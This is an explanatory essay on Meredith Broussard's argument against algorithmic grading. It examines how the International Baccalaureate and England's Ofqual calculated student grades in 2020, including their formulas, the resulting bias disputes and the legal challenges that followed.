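# Meredith Broussard on automated grading and the 2020 exam algorithms

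## Broussard's argument against algorithmic grades

When the Covid-19 pandemic closed schools across much of the world in spring 2020, two large examination systems replaced their final exams with calculated grades, which are produced by a statistical model. One was the International Baccalaureate (IB), which awards an international school diploma. The other was England's A levels, the subject exams that decide most university places there, overseen by the exam regulator Ofqual. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, concluded from the IB's results that summer that algorithms should not assign student grades. She regards such grading as technochauvinism, her word for the bias toward seeing computational solutions as superior to all others.

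### The two qualifications and the cancelled exams

Students on the IB diploma usually take six subjects in their last two years of school, and the IB grades each subject from 1 to 7. Avi Asher-Schapiro reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation in August 2020 that the programme reached more than 150 countries. About 160,000 students take IB courses each year, nearly 90,000 of them in the United States, according to a Reuters report that Gulf Times carried that summer. In an ordinary year, final exams account for most of a student's mark. The IB grades those exams itself, while teachers mark the coursework and the IB spot-checks their marking. A levels each cover one subject, and students in England typically take three at about age 18, with grades from A* to E.

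Both sets of grades matter so much because students apply to university before they sit their final exams. Their teachers predict their grades, and universities make offers that depend on the final results. A student whose results fall short can lose the place. In the United States, a good IB grade can also earn college credit, which lets a student skip some introductory courses and avoid paying for them.

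The British government announced on 18 March 2020, five days before the national lockdown, that England's exams would not go ahead. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had indicated that it would rather hold socially distanced exams or delay them. By the end of the month, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had instructed Ofqual to develop a statistical model instead. The IB cancelled its May exams and used what it called an "awarding model". IB students received their grades in July, and A-level students on 13 August.

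### Broussard's work and the idea of technochauvinism

Broussard came to the subject as a programmer. In her doctoral thesis, *Investigating AI*, Broussard (2025) recounts that she studied computer science and English literature, worked on AI in the telecom industry, and then left technology for journalism. Around 2011 she took up data journalism, which she defines as finding stories in numbers and using numbers to tell stories.

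In an early project, Broussard investigated whether Philadelphia's public schools had the books their students needed for the state's standardised tests. No existing software could answer that, so she built Stacked Up, a variation on an expert system, which is an older kind of AI that works from rules a programmer writes down. It laid out public data so that a reporter could look for stories in them. She used it to report on textbook shortages, and also asked how much money each school would need to make up what it lacked. In *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018), she argues that the schools did poorly because the companies behind the most important state and local exams also publish textbooks containing many of the answers, and low-income districts cannot afford the books. If she is right, a school's low scores partly reflect its book budget. That would give her reason to distrust a model that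 treats a school's past results as information about its present students.

*Artificial Unintelligence* also introduced the word technochauvinism for the belief that computers are superior to humans. In *Splitting the Cookie* (2023), an essay adapted from her later book *More Than a Glitch* (2023), Broussard adds that this amounts to believing that the people who make and program computers are better than everyone else. She favors using the right tool for the task, which is sometimes a computer and sometimes, in an example from her thesis, a book in the hands of a child on a parent's lap. She does not object to computing itself. She has built AI tools for reporters, and for *More Than a Glitch* she ran her own mammograms through an open-source cancer detector, which flagged her cancer.

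Much of Broussard's argument rests on a distinction between mathematical and social fairness, which the essay's title refers to. She gives the example of two children who want the last cookie. A computer would give each child half, which is mathematically fair. In practice one half is always bigger, and Broussard recalls taking the bigger half and letting her younger brother choose the evening's television. Both were content with this unequal division, which she calls socially fair. She argues that computers can calculate only mathematical fairness, and that this is why they go wrong when people use them to settle social questions.

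The distinction is less sharp than it looks in the story. A programmer who knew how much each child valued cookies and television could write a program that proposed the same trade. But the children would still have to agree to it, and their agreement is probably the part of the story that applies to grades. The IB could apply one formula to every student and still give a student a result she had no reason to accept as a judgement of her own work.

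### Isabel Castañeda's grades

Isabel Castañeda, a high school student in Colorado, is the central example. According to the Reuters report in Gulf Times, she was among the top-ranking students in her public school. In July 2020 she learned that she had failed several of her IB courses, including higher-level Spanish, her native language. She comes from a low-income family and had spent two years trying to earn as many college credits as she could. Without those credits, she expected to take longer to finish her degree at Colorado State University, at a cost of "thousands of dollars".

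Broussard tells this story in chapter 5 of *More Than a Glitch*. The review of the book in American Scientist (2023) adds that Castañeda's school had very low success rates on IB exams, and concludes that she was in effect punished for where she lived and studied. (The review calls her subject "AP Spanish", but Advanced Placement, or AP, is a separate programme that the American non-profit College Board runs.)

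The case is strong evidence that something went wrong, but weaker evidence of what it was. The IB told Reuters that its model had three main components: coursework, teachers' predictions, and a "school context" built from the school's record. Reuters did not report Castañeda's coursework marks or her predicted grades. If either were low, that could have lowered her result, whether or not the school's record also did.

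### The steps from one model to a general rule

Broussard first made her case in a New York Times column of September 2020, *When Algorithms Give Real Students Imaginary Grades*. Going by the summary of the column that GCDI, a digital initiative at the City University of New York, published under the same title, and by her later work, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. When exams became impossible, institutions preferred a computational answer.
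2. The model they used drew on data about schools as well as about students.
3. Those data reflect inequalities of race and class.
4. The model therefore graded individuals partly by where they studied.
5. So "Algorithms should not be used to assign student grades."

The first four claims are mainly factual, so evidence could support or undermine them. The conclusion is a value judgement that depends on at least one other value judgement, namely that a grade ought to reflect what the individual student has achieved.

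Institutions clearly used a computational answer, but it is harder to establish that they preferred one because they believed computers were superior. Other organisations found alternatives in 2020. The College Board moved its AP exams online, and the ACT, an American admissions test, postponed its sittings. Iris Palmer, an education policy adviser at the think tank New America, told Reuters she had never heard of anyone using a statistical model to assign grades. So the IB had other options and picked an unusual one. The charge of technochauvinism fits England's regulator, Ofqual, less well, because Ofqual would have preferred to hold exams and a minister instructed it to build its model.

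The IB confirms in its own account that school data went into the model. Some retellings go beyond that account. GCDI, for example, lists students' socio-economic demographics among the inputs, but the IB does not. Broussard's argument does not depend on that input, because where rich and poor students attend different schools, a school's record can carry much of the same information even if nobody enters a student's income or race.

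Several researchers who spoke to Reuters thought the data were tainted in this way. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said the educational system already produces discriminatory outcomes, so a model built on its records starts with a problem. Nearly 60% of the American public schools that offer the IB are "Title I" schools, which have large numbers of low-income students, so many students stood to lose if she was right. These researchers were warning about what such a model could do, but Broussard states as a finding that the system was biased and that lower-income students lost college places or credit because of it. The Reuters reporting supports part of her claim. Students, parents and teachers described universities withdrawing offers after the results came out, and Castañeda lost her credits. But the reporting does not show that poorer students lost places or credit more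 often than richer ones.

The IB's main statistical defence does not show that the grades were unbiased. The IB pointed to a bulletin in which average scores for 2020 were in line with earlier years, but the average would stay the same if 100 students at a poor school each dropped a grade and 100 at a rich school each gained one. Settling the question would require comparing the 2020 results, by school and by group, with those from years in which students sat the exams.

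Students and teachers objected most strongly to grading people by where they studied, and more than 20,000 students signed a petition against the model. One IB teacher at an American public school told Reuters that the IB was taking what other teachers and other students had done and "projecting it on to these kids". Using school data does have a reasonable defence, however. Grace Abuhamad, a policy adviser at the AI company Element AI, pointed out that some schools inflate their predictions or coursework marks, and that a model has to allow for this. Otherwise, inflated marks elsewhere put students at honest schools at a disadvantage.

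*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias that discusses the A-level case, tries to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of school data. It argues that correcting a school's predictions by their past accuracy is reasonable as long as few teachers leave and the school's grading habits stay stable, and that the unfairness came from forcing individual results to follow the school's historical pattern in fine detail. The stability condition matters, and Palmer had raised the same worry about the IB, saying that in schools with high turnover or few resources the method "could really not work well".

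This objection is narrower than Broussard's and would allow a better-designed model, which her rule forbids. Four claims about one model in one emergency are not enough to support a rule against all algorithmic grading, and the rest of the support seems to come from her view of what education is for. When MIT Technology Review asked her about predictive grading in *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI* (2023), she did not mention bias. As a professor she wants "to believe in the possibility of change", and an algorithm that infers a student's future from the kind of student they are goes against the point of teaching. This objection would apply even if the prediction were accurate. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on AI in education that cites her column, similarly argues that checking the A-level algorithm for fairness between groups would not have fixed it, because its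 premise was to award high-stakes grades on the basis of past performance.

This reasoning concerns prediction. In *Splitting the Cookie*, Broussard also lists grading essays among the things that algorithms cannot do, but essay-grading software scores something the student has actually written. The objection to judging a student by her school's past does not apply to essay grading without further argument.

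Broussard's argument is primarily about the IB. When she summarises the education chapter of *More Than a Glitch* in her thesis, the IB's algorithm is her only example, and American Scientist describes the chapter without mentioning Ofqual. Applying her reasoning to A levels therefore extends it. This is a natural extension because both models used schools' past results, but her explanation may fit the details of the English model better or worse than those of the IB's.

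### Abandoning some systems and auditing others

Broussard mostly advises schools to avoid these systems. American Scientist reports that she urges communities and administrators to "resist the siren call" of predictive grading, and she is willing to see schools slow down or abandon their use of algorithms. Yet she also wants all technology audited, and told MIT Technology Review that she was very optimistic about what auditing could do. The two recommendations are in tension, since people normally audit a system so they can keep using it.

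Broussard explains auditing in *How to Investigate an Algorithm* (2023), an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. Auditing means examining an algorithm for bias or unfairness and then revising it. She has consulted for ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's auditing company. Its auditors start by asking what it would mean for the algorithm to work, and how it could fail and for whom. They may read the code, run statistical tests, inspect the data, and compare results across subgroups such as darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Outsiders such as journalists can also audit a system without access to its code.

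Auditors also have to choose a definition of fairness. Broussard counts about 21 mathematical definitions and calls them mutually exclusive, which is too strong for the whole set but true of some important pairs. For a model that grades students at rich and poor schools, one definition requires each group's average grade to match what that group would have averaged in the exams. Another requires both groups to receive the same average grade. If the groups would have earned different averages in the exams, no model can satisfy both definitions, and auditors can't use mathematics to settle which one matters more.

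Auditing and abandonment can be combined in two ways. One is to audit each system and then decide whether to abandon it. Broussard's account of New York City's algorithm task force suggests this reading. The group disbanded after about a year without getting the data it needed, and she concludes that people must be able to say "no" to a system that works badly. But this reading would allow a grading model that passed its audit, which contradicts the rule in her column. The other way is to rule out some uses from the start and audit the rest. Broussard treats facial recognition in policing this way, opposing it even when told that a ban would discourage efforts to make it fairer.

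The second reading fits the column better. It leaves open how to tell which uses are unacceptable, and Broussard's reasons differ from case to case. Against police technology she cites a history of harm in overpoliced neighbourhoods, and against predicted grades she cites students' capacity to change. Evidence from an audit could change a judgement based on past harm, but hardly one based on students' capacity to change. Even so, an audit of the IB's model would have been useful in 2020 even if the model were dropped, because it could have found out which students had lost grades and how many of them were in Castañeda's position.

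## How the International Baccalaureate calculated grades

The IB said it based its 2020 grades on coursework, teachers' predictions and the school's record, but it did not publish the formula that combined them. A chemistry teacher and an anonymous collaborator worked out much of the formula from students' marks. Their reconstruction gives a rough idea of how much a school's record could have lowered the grades of a student like Isabel Castañeda.

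### The three inputs

In most subjects, the IB had outside examiners mark every piece of coursework, which it calls internal assessment, instead of spot-checking teachers' marking. It had told schools about this beforehand in *IB Assessment for May 2020 examination session during COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). A maths teacher in the Middle East told Wired, in *Meet the Secret Algorithm That's Keeping Students Out of College* (2020), that his school had submitted its coursework before the IB announced that coursework would help decide grades, while students elsewhere still had time to improve theirs.

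The second input was the teacher's predicted grade, but the IB would not rely on predictions alone because 55% of grades between 2010 and 2015 had differed from the prediction by at least one grade. Many grades would still have missed their predictions if the exams had gone ahead, so the grades below prediction that later drew complaints are not by themselves evidence that the model failed.

The third input was the school factor, an adjustment that the IB applied equally to every student taking a subject at the same level in one school. The IB explained in *Awarding May 2020 results further information* that the factor was based on how accurate the school's past predictions had been and whether its students had done better or worse in exams than in coursework. If a school's chemistry teachers had usually predicted one grade too high, for example, the factor would lower the mark of everyone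 in the class.

A factor like this can correct a school's average error but not a teacher's errors about individual students. Suppose a teacher predicts a 5 for two students, one of whom would have earned a 6 and the other a 4. Her predictions are right on average, so a school with that record would get no correction, and both predictions would stay wrong. The 55% figure counts individual errors like these, so it supports using coursework more than using a school factor.

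For schools with no past results, the IB used a formula that pooled information from every school taking the subject and relied on coursework marks and predicted grades. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a University of Utah professor who studies automated decisions, told Wired that this was a "red flag", because it meant calculating some students' grades differently from others'. But using a school's very short record could be worse. If predictions typically miss by about one grade, the average for four past students will typically be off by half a grade through chance alone, compared with a sixth of a grade for 36 students. Constance Lavergne, whose son was in a small class, raised the same worry about noisy results.

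The IB's model was an algorithm in the ordinary sense, even if it was not AI. The IB itself insisted that it had used "an IB awarding model, not a computer-based algorithm". Teachers' predictions and examiners' coursework marks were two of the inputs, but the IB combined the inputs by calculation. Antony Furlong, its manager for assessment research and design, said in a video that the system created "a bespoke equation" for every school. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the case but notes that the statistical algorithm fell outside its definition of AI. Broussard's rule is about algorithms, so her argument still applies to the model despite the IB's denial.

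### A reconstruction of the formula

The chemistry teacher, who worked at Li Po Chun United World College in Hong Kong, published the reconstruction online as *How M20 IB grades were calculated* (M20 means the May 2020 session). It starts from each student's predicted grade, coursework mark and "scaled mark", a total out of 100 that the IB converts into a grade. The teacher used a spreadsheet to search for a formula that would produce the scaled marks, and found one that worked for every student in the class:

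scaled mark = X × predicted grade % + Y × coursework % + Z

X and Y are weights that depend on the subject, the level and the exam time zone. Z is the same for everyone at a school who takes the subject at that level, and the teacher takes it to be the IB's school factor. The formula uses the predicted grade as a percentage of 7.

For the teacher's higher-level chemistry class, X was 0.522, Y was 0.325 and Z was 7.2. A student with a predicted grade of 5 has a percentage of 71.4. If examiners gave her 12 out of 24 for coursework, or 50%, her scaled mark would be:

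0.522 × 71.4 + 0.325 × 50 + 7.2 ≈ 61

Under the grade boundaries for higher-level chemistry, a 61 was a 4, one below her predicted grade. Boundaries varied a lot between subjects, and a 61 would have earned a 7 in standard-level physics in another time zone.

The teacher estimates that the school a student attended usually made a difference of 2 to 3 points. In this class, that equals about two coursework marks out of 24 and is much less than the effect of a one-grade difference in prediction, which is about 7.5 points. Such a shift changes a grade only when the student is near a boundary. If the boundary for a 5 were 63, for example, two more points would raise the student on 61 to a 5 but would not change the grade of a classmate on 56.

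The teacher calls this effect minor, which seems fair for a single mark. But grade boundaries are often about 10 points apart, so if students' marks are spread evenly between them, a shift of 2 to 3 points changes 20% to 30% of grades. A student who lost 2 to 3 points in all six subjects would lose between one and two grade points on average, which could be enough to miss a university offer.

The perfect fit is good evidence that the formula has the right shape. A formula with three adjustable numbers can usually fit any three students, but it is very unlikely to fit a whole class by chance. When the teacher left out Z, some students' marks were off by 3 to 5 points.

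However, the fit does not show what Z contains. A Z of 10 could be a single quantity or the sum of two different quantities, such as 7 and 3. At the collaborator's school, Z was +6.75 in chemistry and −6.56 in physics. The teacher assumes the school was strong in both subjects, and so suspects Z depends heavily on the subject as well as the school. To isolate the effect of the school, someone would have to compare Z for the same subject and level across many schools.

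The teacher and collaborator had data from only a few schools and subjects, including chemistry, biology, economics, maths and English. The teacher described the collaborator's school as academically elite and was still asking for science data from the Americas. The estimate of 2 to 3 points may therefore be inaccurate for a public school in Colorado.

### Castañeda and the school factor

Broussard says that Castañeda failed courses because her school's poor record pulled down her grades. The IB's account of the school factor seems to rule this out. In *IB update on May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme results*, published in August, the IB said that the school context was "not based on previous cohorts' performance", and that it had instead used the accuracy of predictions and the relationship between coursework, exams and final results. The chemistry teacher disagrees,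 and thinks that students at historically higher-achieving schools got better marks as a result. But the teacher also admits that there was too little data to work out what Z contained, so this is closer to a guess.

The collaborator proposed a version of the formula that fits the IB's description better. In chemistry, apart from a constant that may be the same for every school, the school's adjustment comes to roughly:

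6.8 × (past average grade − past average prediction) + 0.325 × (past average overall mark − past average coursework mark)

Suppose past students at two schools both averaged a grade of 4 and an overall mark of 50%. At school A, teachers had predicted an average grade of 5, and coursework had averaged 60%. At school B, predictions had averaged 4 and coursework 50%. Students at school A lose about 10 points, 6.8 because of the predictions and about 3.3 because of the coursework. Students at school B lose none. The two schools had the same past results, so in this version a school's poor record alone does not make a student lose points.

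A strong student at School A would still lose about a whole grade because teachers there had been too optimistic about earlier students, even if her own teacher had predicted her grade accurately. So the IB's distinction is real, but it does not answer the complaint that the model graded people by where they studied.

The two kinds of factor could overlap in practice. Because 7 is the highest grade, no teacher can over-predict a student who earns one, so schools with many 7s have less room to over-predict than schools with low results. A factor that corrected for over-prediction could lower marks more often at low-scoring schools, even if nobody intended it to. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* states that the model penalised exceptional students at schools with poor records, but its sources are news reports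 and the IB's description, which do not compare results across schools.

Whether the school factor explains Castañeda's grades depends a lot on what her teachers predicted. Asher-Schapiro reported that she ranked high in her school, but a student can rank near the top of a school with low IB results without having high predicted grades. If Castañeda's predicted grade in Spanish was a 6, she would have had to drop three grades to reach a 3. A school effect of 2 to 3 points could not have caused that drop, and even school A's 10 points would account for only about one of those grades. If her predicted grade was a 4, which the chemistry teacher describes as barely passing, 2 or 3 points could have been enough.

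Low coursework marks are another possible cause. The chemistry teacher complained that examiners had given four students eight marks fewer out of 24 than expected, which lowered each student's scaled mark by about 11 points. This is one teacher's view of their own students, but it shows that a disputed coursework mark could matter more than the usual school effect.

Broussard's explanation for Castañeda's failed courses is plausible, but it may be right about only some of them. Nobody can check it without Castañeda's marks and her school's factor in each subject.

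### The July results and the August revision

The average diploma score in July was 29.90 points out of 45, up from 29.62 the year before, according to Times Higher Education's *Controversy erupts over final International Baccalaureate results* (2020). The IB told Wired that it had checked its system against five years of past results. But many students reported large drops from their predicted totals, such as from 41 to 34 or from 38 to 28. One student, whose score fell from 43 to 35 while a friend's rose from 34 to 36, suspected that the IB had adjusted his school's results to match its past distribution.

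The reconstruction suggests a different explanation for such cases. Differences in coursework can raise one student and lower another in the same subject. The school factor cannot do this by itself, because it moves everyone in a class in the same direction. The weight on predictions could also have contributed. In the chemistry formula, one grade of prediction is worth about 7.5 points, but a grade often spans about 10. This narrows the gaps between students' predicted grades, so a student with very high predictions tends to slip unless her coursework is also very strong, while a student with low predictions tends to gain.

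On 14 July the IB opened an additional review service, and around 700 of the 3,020 schools that had received results asked for a review by the deadline a month later. The IB then revised grades under a new rule and released the results on 17 August; no grades went down. If a student's predicted grade was no more than one grade below her coursework grade, her final grade rose to the coursework grade if it had been lower. For example, a student with a predicted grade of 6, a coursework grade of 5 and an original final grade of 4 received a 5.

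For students who qualified, a school's record could no longer hold the final grade below the coursework grade. Students whom the school factor had helped kept their gains. But David James, deputy head of Bryanston School in England, pointed out in Tes' *IB offers new grades to tackle ‘algorithm’ controversy* (2020) that the new rule did nothing for students whose coursework grade was more than one grade above their prediction. If two students both had a coursework grade of 6 and an original final grade of 4, the one with a predicted grade of 5 would rise to a 6, but the one with a predicted grade of 4 would stay on a 4. A one-grade difference in prediction could therefore become a two-grade difference in the result, even though the IB knew that predictions were often off by one grade.

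The revision also made the coursework marks more important. Examiners had marked more than 920,000 pieces of coursework, and James still had "major concerns about the standard of marking". Students with high predictions and weak coursework gained little or nothing. In September a students' group told Tes that, by its own estimate, about 20,000 of the 170,343 candidates were still unsatisfied. The group asked the IB to award predicted grades instead (*Legal challenge possible over IB results*, 2020).

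The August rule was also an algorithm, but it was simple enough for any student to check and used no school data. It therefore removed what Broussard most objected to in the IB's model, but it still violated her principle that algorithms should not assign grades.

### The Norwegian inquiry and possible lawsuits

Students also complained to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet. Grades are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union law that also applies in Norway. On 8 August 2020, Datatilsynet issued a draft decision ordering the IB to redo its grades, according to O'Hare and Amparbeng in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. It considered the model unfair because the IB had adjusted students' grades based on how others at their school had performed, and not transparent enough because the IB had not explained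 how it weighted the inputs. It also considered the grades inaccurate because school context might not reflect a student's ability. The inaccuracy is harder to assess, since nobody knows what students would have scored if the exams had taken place.

Malgorzata Cyndecka, a law professor at the University of Bergen, argued in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR* that the IB had clearly broken the law by profiling students, that is, by using automated processing of personal data to evaluate them. In her view, the teachers' involvement did not change this, because a decision can still count as automated when people supply the inputs if nobody meaningfully reviews the result. After receiving letters from graduates and parents, Norway's education ministry also wrote to the IB to ask how the 2020 grading differed from normal.

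Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020) pointed out that if the draft order became final, the IB might have to redo every grade that relied on school data, whatever the student's nationality. The IB had until 21 August to respond. The IB's lawyers denied that it had broken the law and challenged Datatilsynet's authority to investigate, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020). They argued that the IB's relevant operations were in the United Kingdom, so the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, should handle complaints.

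Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, was in talks with families about a possible legal challenge. In early September the founder of a parents' group told Tes that about 50 people had expressed strong interest in one, and the British regulator said it was "engaging" with the IB and Norway. None of these accounts records a final Norwegian order or a filed lawsuit, so it is unclear whether either followed. According to Datatilsynet's annual report, *Årsrapport for 2020*, that year's 13 penalty decisions concerned camera surveillance, information security, workplace monitoring and credit checks. But the draft decision had called for new grades, not a fine, so the list of penalties does not show what happened to the case.

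The IB also defended its model by saying that Ofqual, the English regulator, had approved it. The IB had apparently submitted the model to Ofqual before using it and again before issuing results. Within a week of the July results, Ofqual was reportedly looking into the IB's grading while preparing to release A-level grades from its own model.

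## How Ofqual calculated A-level grades

Ofqual used schools' past results more directly than the IB, whose school factor moved everyone in a class by the same amount. Ofqual's method, the direct centre performance model, predicted how many of each grade a school would have earned in a subject, then gave them out in the order the school had ranked its students. Ofqual published the details on results day in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

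### Grades and rankings from schools

Schools submitted a centre assessment grade for each student in each subject, which was the grade they thought the student would most likely have achieved if exams had gone ahead. They also submitted a rank order of their students in each subject, from strongest to weakest.

Ofqual wanted rankings because teachers are usually better at comparing students than at predicting grades. A teacher who predicts one grade too high for everyone gets every grade wrong but may still have the order right. In the research Ofqual reviewed, about half of teachers' estimates were correct, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. The correlation between estimates and actual grades was 0.76 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Ofqual took this to mean that teachers could rank their students accurately, so for most classes it kept the rankings and replaced the grades teachers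 had predicted.

### The formula

For each grade, the model predicted the percentage of a school's students who would get that grade or higher:

P = c + r(q − p)

- P is the prediction for this year's students.
- c is the percentage of the school's students who reached that grade in recent years.
- q is the percentage of this year's students who would reach it if they did as well as students across the country with similar prior attainment.
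- p is the same figure for the school's past students.
- r is the share of students whose prior attainment is on record, either this year or in the past years, whichever is lower.

For A levels, prior attainment meant a student's average score in her GCSEs, the exams that students in England take at about age 16. The exam boards, which run A levels and award the grades, found q and p by sorting students nationally into ten bands by GCSE score and looking up the grades each band had earned in the subject. In Ofqual's example, 94.5% of students in the top band had earned at least a B, compared with 26.3% in the fifth band. So a school with four students in the top band could expect about 3.8 of them to earn at least a B. Adding up the expected numbers from each band gave the figure for the whole class.

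Ofqual's example school has 35 students this year. Over the previous three years, 42.7% of its students got a B or higher. Going by their GCSEs, 38.3% of those past students should have done so, and the figure for this year's students is 43.7%. GCSE records exist for 31 of the 35, so r is 0.89:

42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) ≈ 47.5

That is 16.6 students out of 35, which rounds to 17. The same calculation for grade C gives 28. The student ranked 17th therefore gets a B, and the student ranked 18th gets a C.

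The example school used to do better than its students' GCSEs implied, and the formula preserves that advantage, adjusting only for the change in intake. A student's own GCSE results counted only towards the total for her class, so they did not determine her grade.

In all but the smallest subjects, the exam boards also placed every student on an artificial scale with 100 marks for each grade, spacing them out by rank. In the example, the 18th student is about 92 marks above the line for a C, but the 28th is less than 2 marks above it. The boards then set national cut-scores by moving these lines until results across the country were close to those predicted from the whole year group's GCSEs. If the line for a C had gone up by 3 marks, the 28th student would have dropped to a D for reasons unconnected with her or her school.

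### Students at the top and bottom of the ranking

This core calculation used the centre assessment grade only to help fix the ranking. This was a particular problem for outstanding students at schools with modest records. If nobody at a school had earned an A* in a subject in the previous three years, c was zero. Unless the 2020 intake was stronger, P was also zero, and the model predicted no A* regardless of who ranked first.

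Even a stronger intake might not have been enough to produce an A*. In Ofqual's example, better GCSE results add about 1.2 percentage points to the predicted share of A* grades. For a class of 35 with no past A* grades, that is 0.4 of a student, which rounds to zero. Only a lower national cut-score could then have given the top student an A*.

The same thing happened with failing grades. The model predicts that 96.9% of students at the example school will pass, so 34 pass and the student ranked last fails, even if her teachers expected her to pass. Nationally, schools had proposed failing grades for only 0.3% of A-level entries, but 1.8% failed after Ofqual's adjustments, a difference of nearly 11,000 entries. The total was realistic, since 2.5% of entries had failed in 2019. But the students who failed in 2019 had failed their own exams, whereas in 2020 Ofqual could infer from the model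 at most that someone at a school would probably have failed, and it used the ranking to decide who.

Students at schools where teaching had improved could also lose out, because their grades reflected the old teaching. Ofqual decided not to project a school's upward trend into 2020. It had good reason, since such trends rarely last. Only 0.8% of schools and colleges had improved their GCSE results by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016.

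### Small classes

Ofqual relied more on centre assessment grades when few students took a subject, because past results are a poor guide to how a small class will do. In a class of four, each student is 25% of the total. Ofqual measured entry size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry over the past years, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. If this mean was below 5, students got their centre assessment grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the model to set the grade distribution. Between 5 and 15, it combined the two.

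For example, a school with 8 students this year and 24 over the past three years has a harmonic mean of 12. At that size, the centre assessment grades get 30% of the weight and the model gets 70%. If the school put 80% of its students at B or higher and the model predicted 50%, the combined prediction would be:

0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59%

The exception was narrower than Ofqual's description of it as covering groups of fewer than 15 students suggests. A school with 10 students every year already had a harmonic mean of 15, so its centre assessment grades got no weight.

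Because centre assessment grades were generally generous, students in small classes tended to do better. Ofqual expected this and could have kept the national totals down by marking larger classes more harshly, but it decided that would be unfair to students in those classes. The effect was large in some subjects. The share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and 13.3 in German, compared with 0.8 in maths. About 70% of the schools entering students for music or German were in the smallest size category for that subject, compared with 9% for maths.

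The results also differed by type of school:

| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change (points) | Change at C or above (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 |

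Independent schools, which charge fees, had by far the largest gain in top grades, but they also started from a much higher level. Relative to their 2019 results, independent schools and comprehensives both gained about 10%, and comprehensives gained slightly more at C or above. Colleges did worst, and their share of top grades was still lower than in 2018.

Class size probably explains much of this, since colleges often teach subjects to large groups and independent schools to small ones. Ofqual's figures do not separate the effect of class size from that of changes in the students who entered, so it is hard to say how much it explains.

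### How accurate the model was

Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the grades that students had earned in 2019. In 51 of 55 A levels, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result, excluding schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject. With those schools included, this was true of 41 A levels, although in 2020 many of these small classes would have relied partly or wholly on centre assessment grades.

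The model was much less accurate at predicting exact grades. It was right for 68% of students in history, 61% in maths and only 27% in Italian. If the model had a 60% chance of predicting each of a student's three grades exactly, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 22% chance of getting all three right.

Ofqual responded that exams are imprecise too, because different examiners can give the same work different grades. It found that the model's accuracy was in a similar range to the chance that a student's exam grade matches the one a senior examiner would have given. But this comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because the test assumed that schools had ranked all their students correctly. Any mistakes in the real rankings would have produced further errors. For the same reason, it is unclear how much more accurate the model was than teachers, who in ordinary years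 got about half of grades exactly right.

A better formula would probably not have helped much. Ofqual compared its chosen method with ten others in four A levels, and none of the others increased the share of grades predicted correctly by more than about 2 percentage points in any subject. The main limitation seems to have been the data, because a school's past results and its students' GCSEs do not contain enough information to determine what each student would have achieved.

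### The case for adjusting schools' grades

Ofqual's process lowered 39.1% of centre assessment grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 grades fell by two or more. Schools had been too generous overall, so a lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. Their grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to about 65%. The share at A or above had changed by only 1 percentage point the year before. The education secretary had directed Ofqual to keep the distribution similar to earlier years as far as possible.

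Schools could be too generous overall without any teacher being unreasonable. Suppose ten students each have a 70% chance of getting a B. A teacher could sensibly predict a B for each, but about three would miss it. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 school staff, and nearly all had given the grade a student should be able to achieve, without allowing for some students having a bad day.

Universities could perhaps have allowed for generous grades if every school had been equally generous. But some schools had changed their teachers' grades to match past results before submitting them, while others had not. The strongest part of Ofqual's case is that, as with the IB's model, an adjustment could protect students at the stricter schools.

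Teachers' judgements can also be biased. The research Ofqual reviewed sometimes found differences linked to gender, ethnicity, special educational needs or having English as an additional language, but they were usually small and varied between subjects. Teachers tended to overestimate disadvantaged students more than others, but among high-attaining students they overestimated disadvantaged students less. A strong student from a poor background could therefore do relatively badly under teachers' grades as well as under a model.

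The model could not remove this kind of bias from the rankings because Ofqual had promised not to change them. Ofqual considered adjusting results by group, but that would have meant moving some students above others because of their ethnicity, gender or background. A later Ofqual study found that centre assessment grades were about half a grade higher than grades in previous years, according to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021). Most relationships between grades and the characteristics of students and schools stayed the same, which suggests that teachers were generous to most groups.

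### Whether the model was biased

Ofqual found no evidence that its process had introduced bias. *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a review by Baker and Hawn of the University of Pennsylvania, states that the model gave poorer grades to students at state schools and better grades to students at smaller independent schools, "even better than teacher prediction". Baker and Hawn cite another author for this and did not measure it themselves.

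Ofqual's figures support part of their statement, since independent schools gained the most top grades. But every type of school did better than in 2019. The model raised only 2.2% of grades above what schools had proposed, so few students anywhere can have done better than their teachers predicted.

Ofqual checked whether the gaps in results between groups of students were similar to those in 2018 and 2019. In 2019, students from the richest third of neighbourhoods were 7.6 percentage points more likely to get an A or above than those from the poorest third. With calculated grades, the gap was 7.3 points. The gap between students who were eligible for free school meals and those who were not grew from 6.1 to 7.1 points, but the eligible students had weaker GCSEs than those the year before, which could explain the change.

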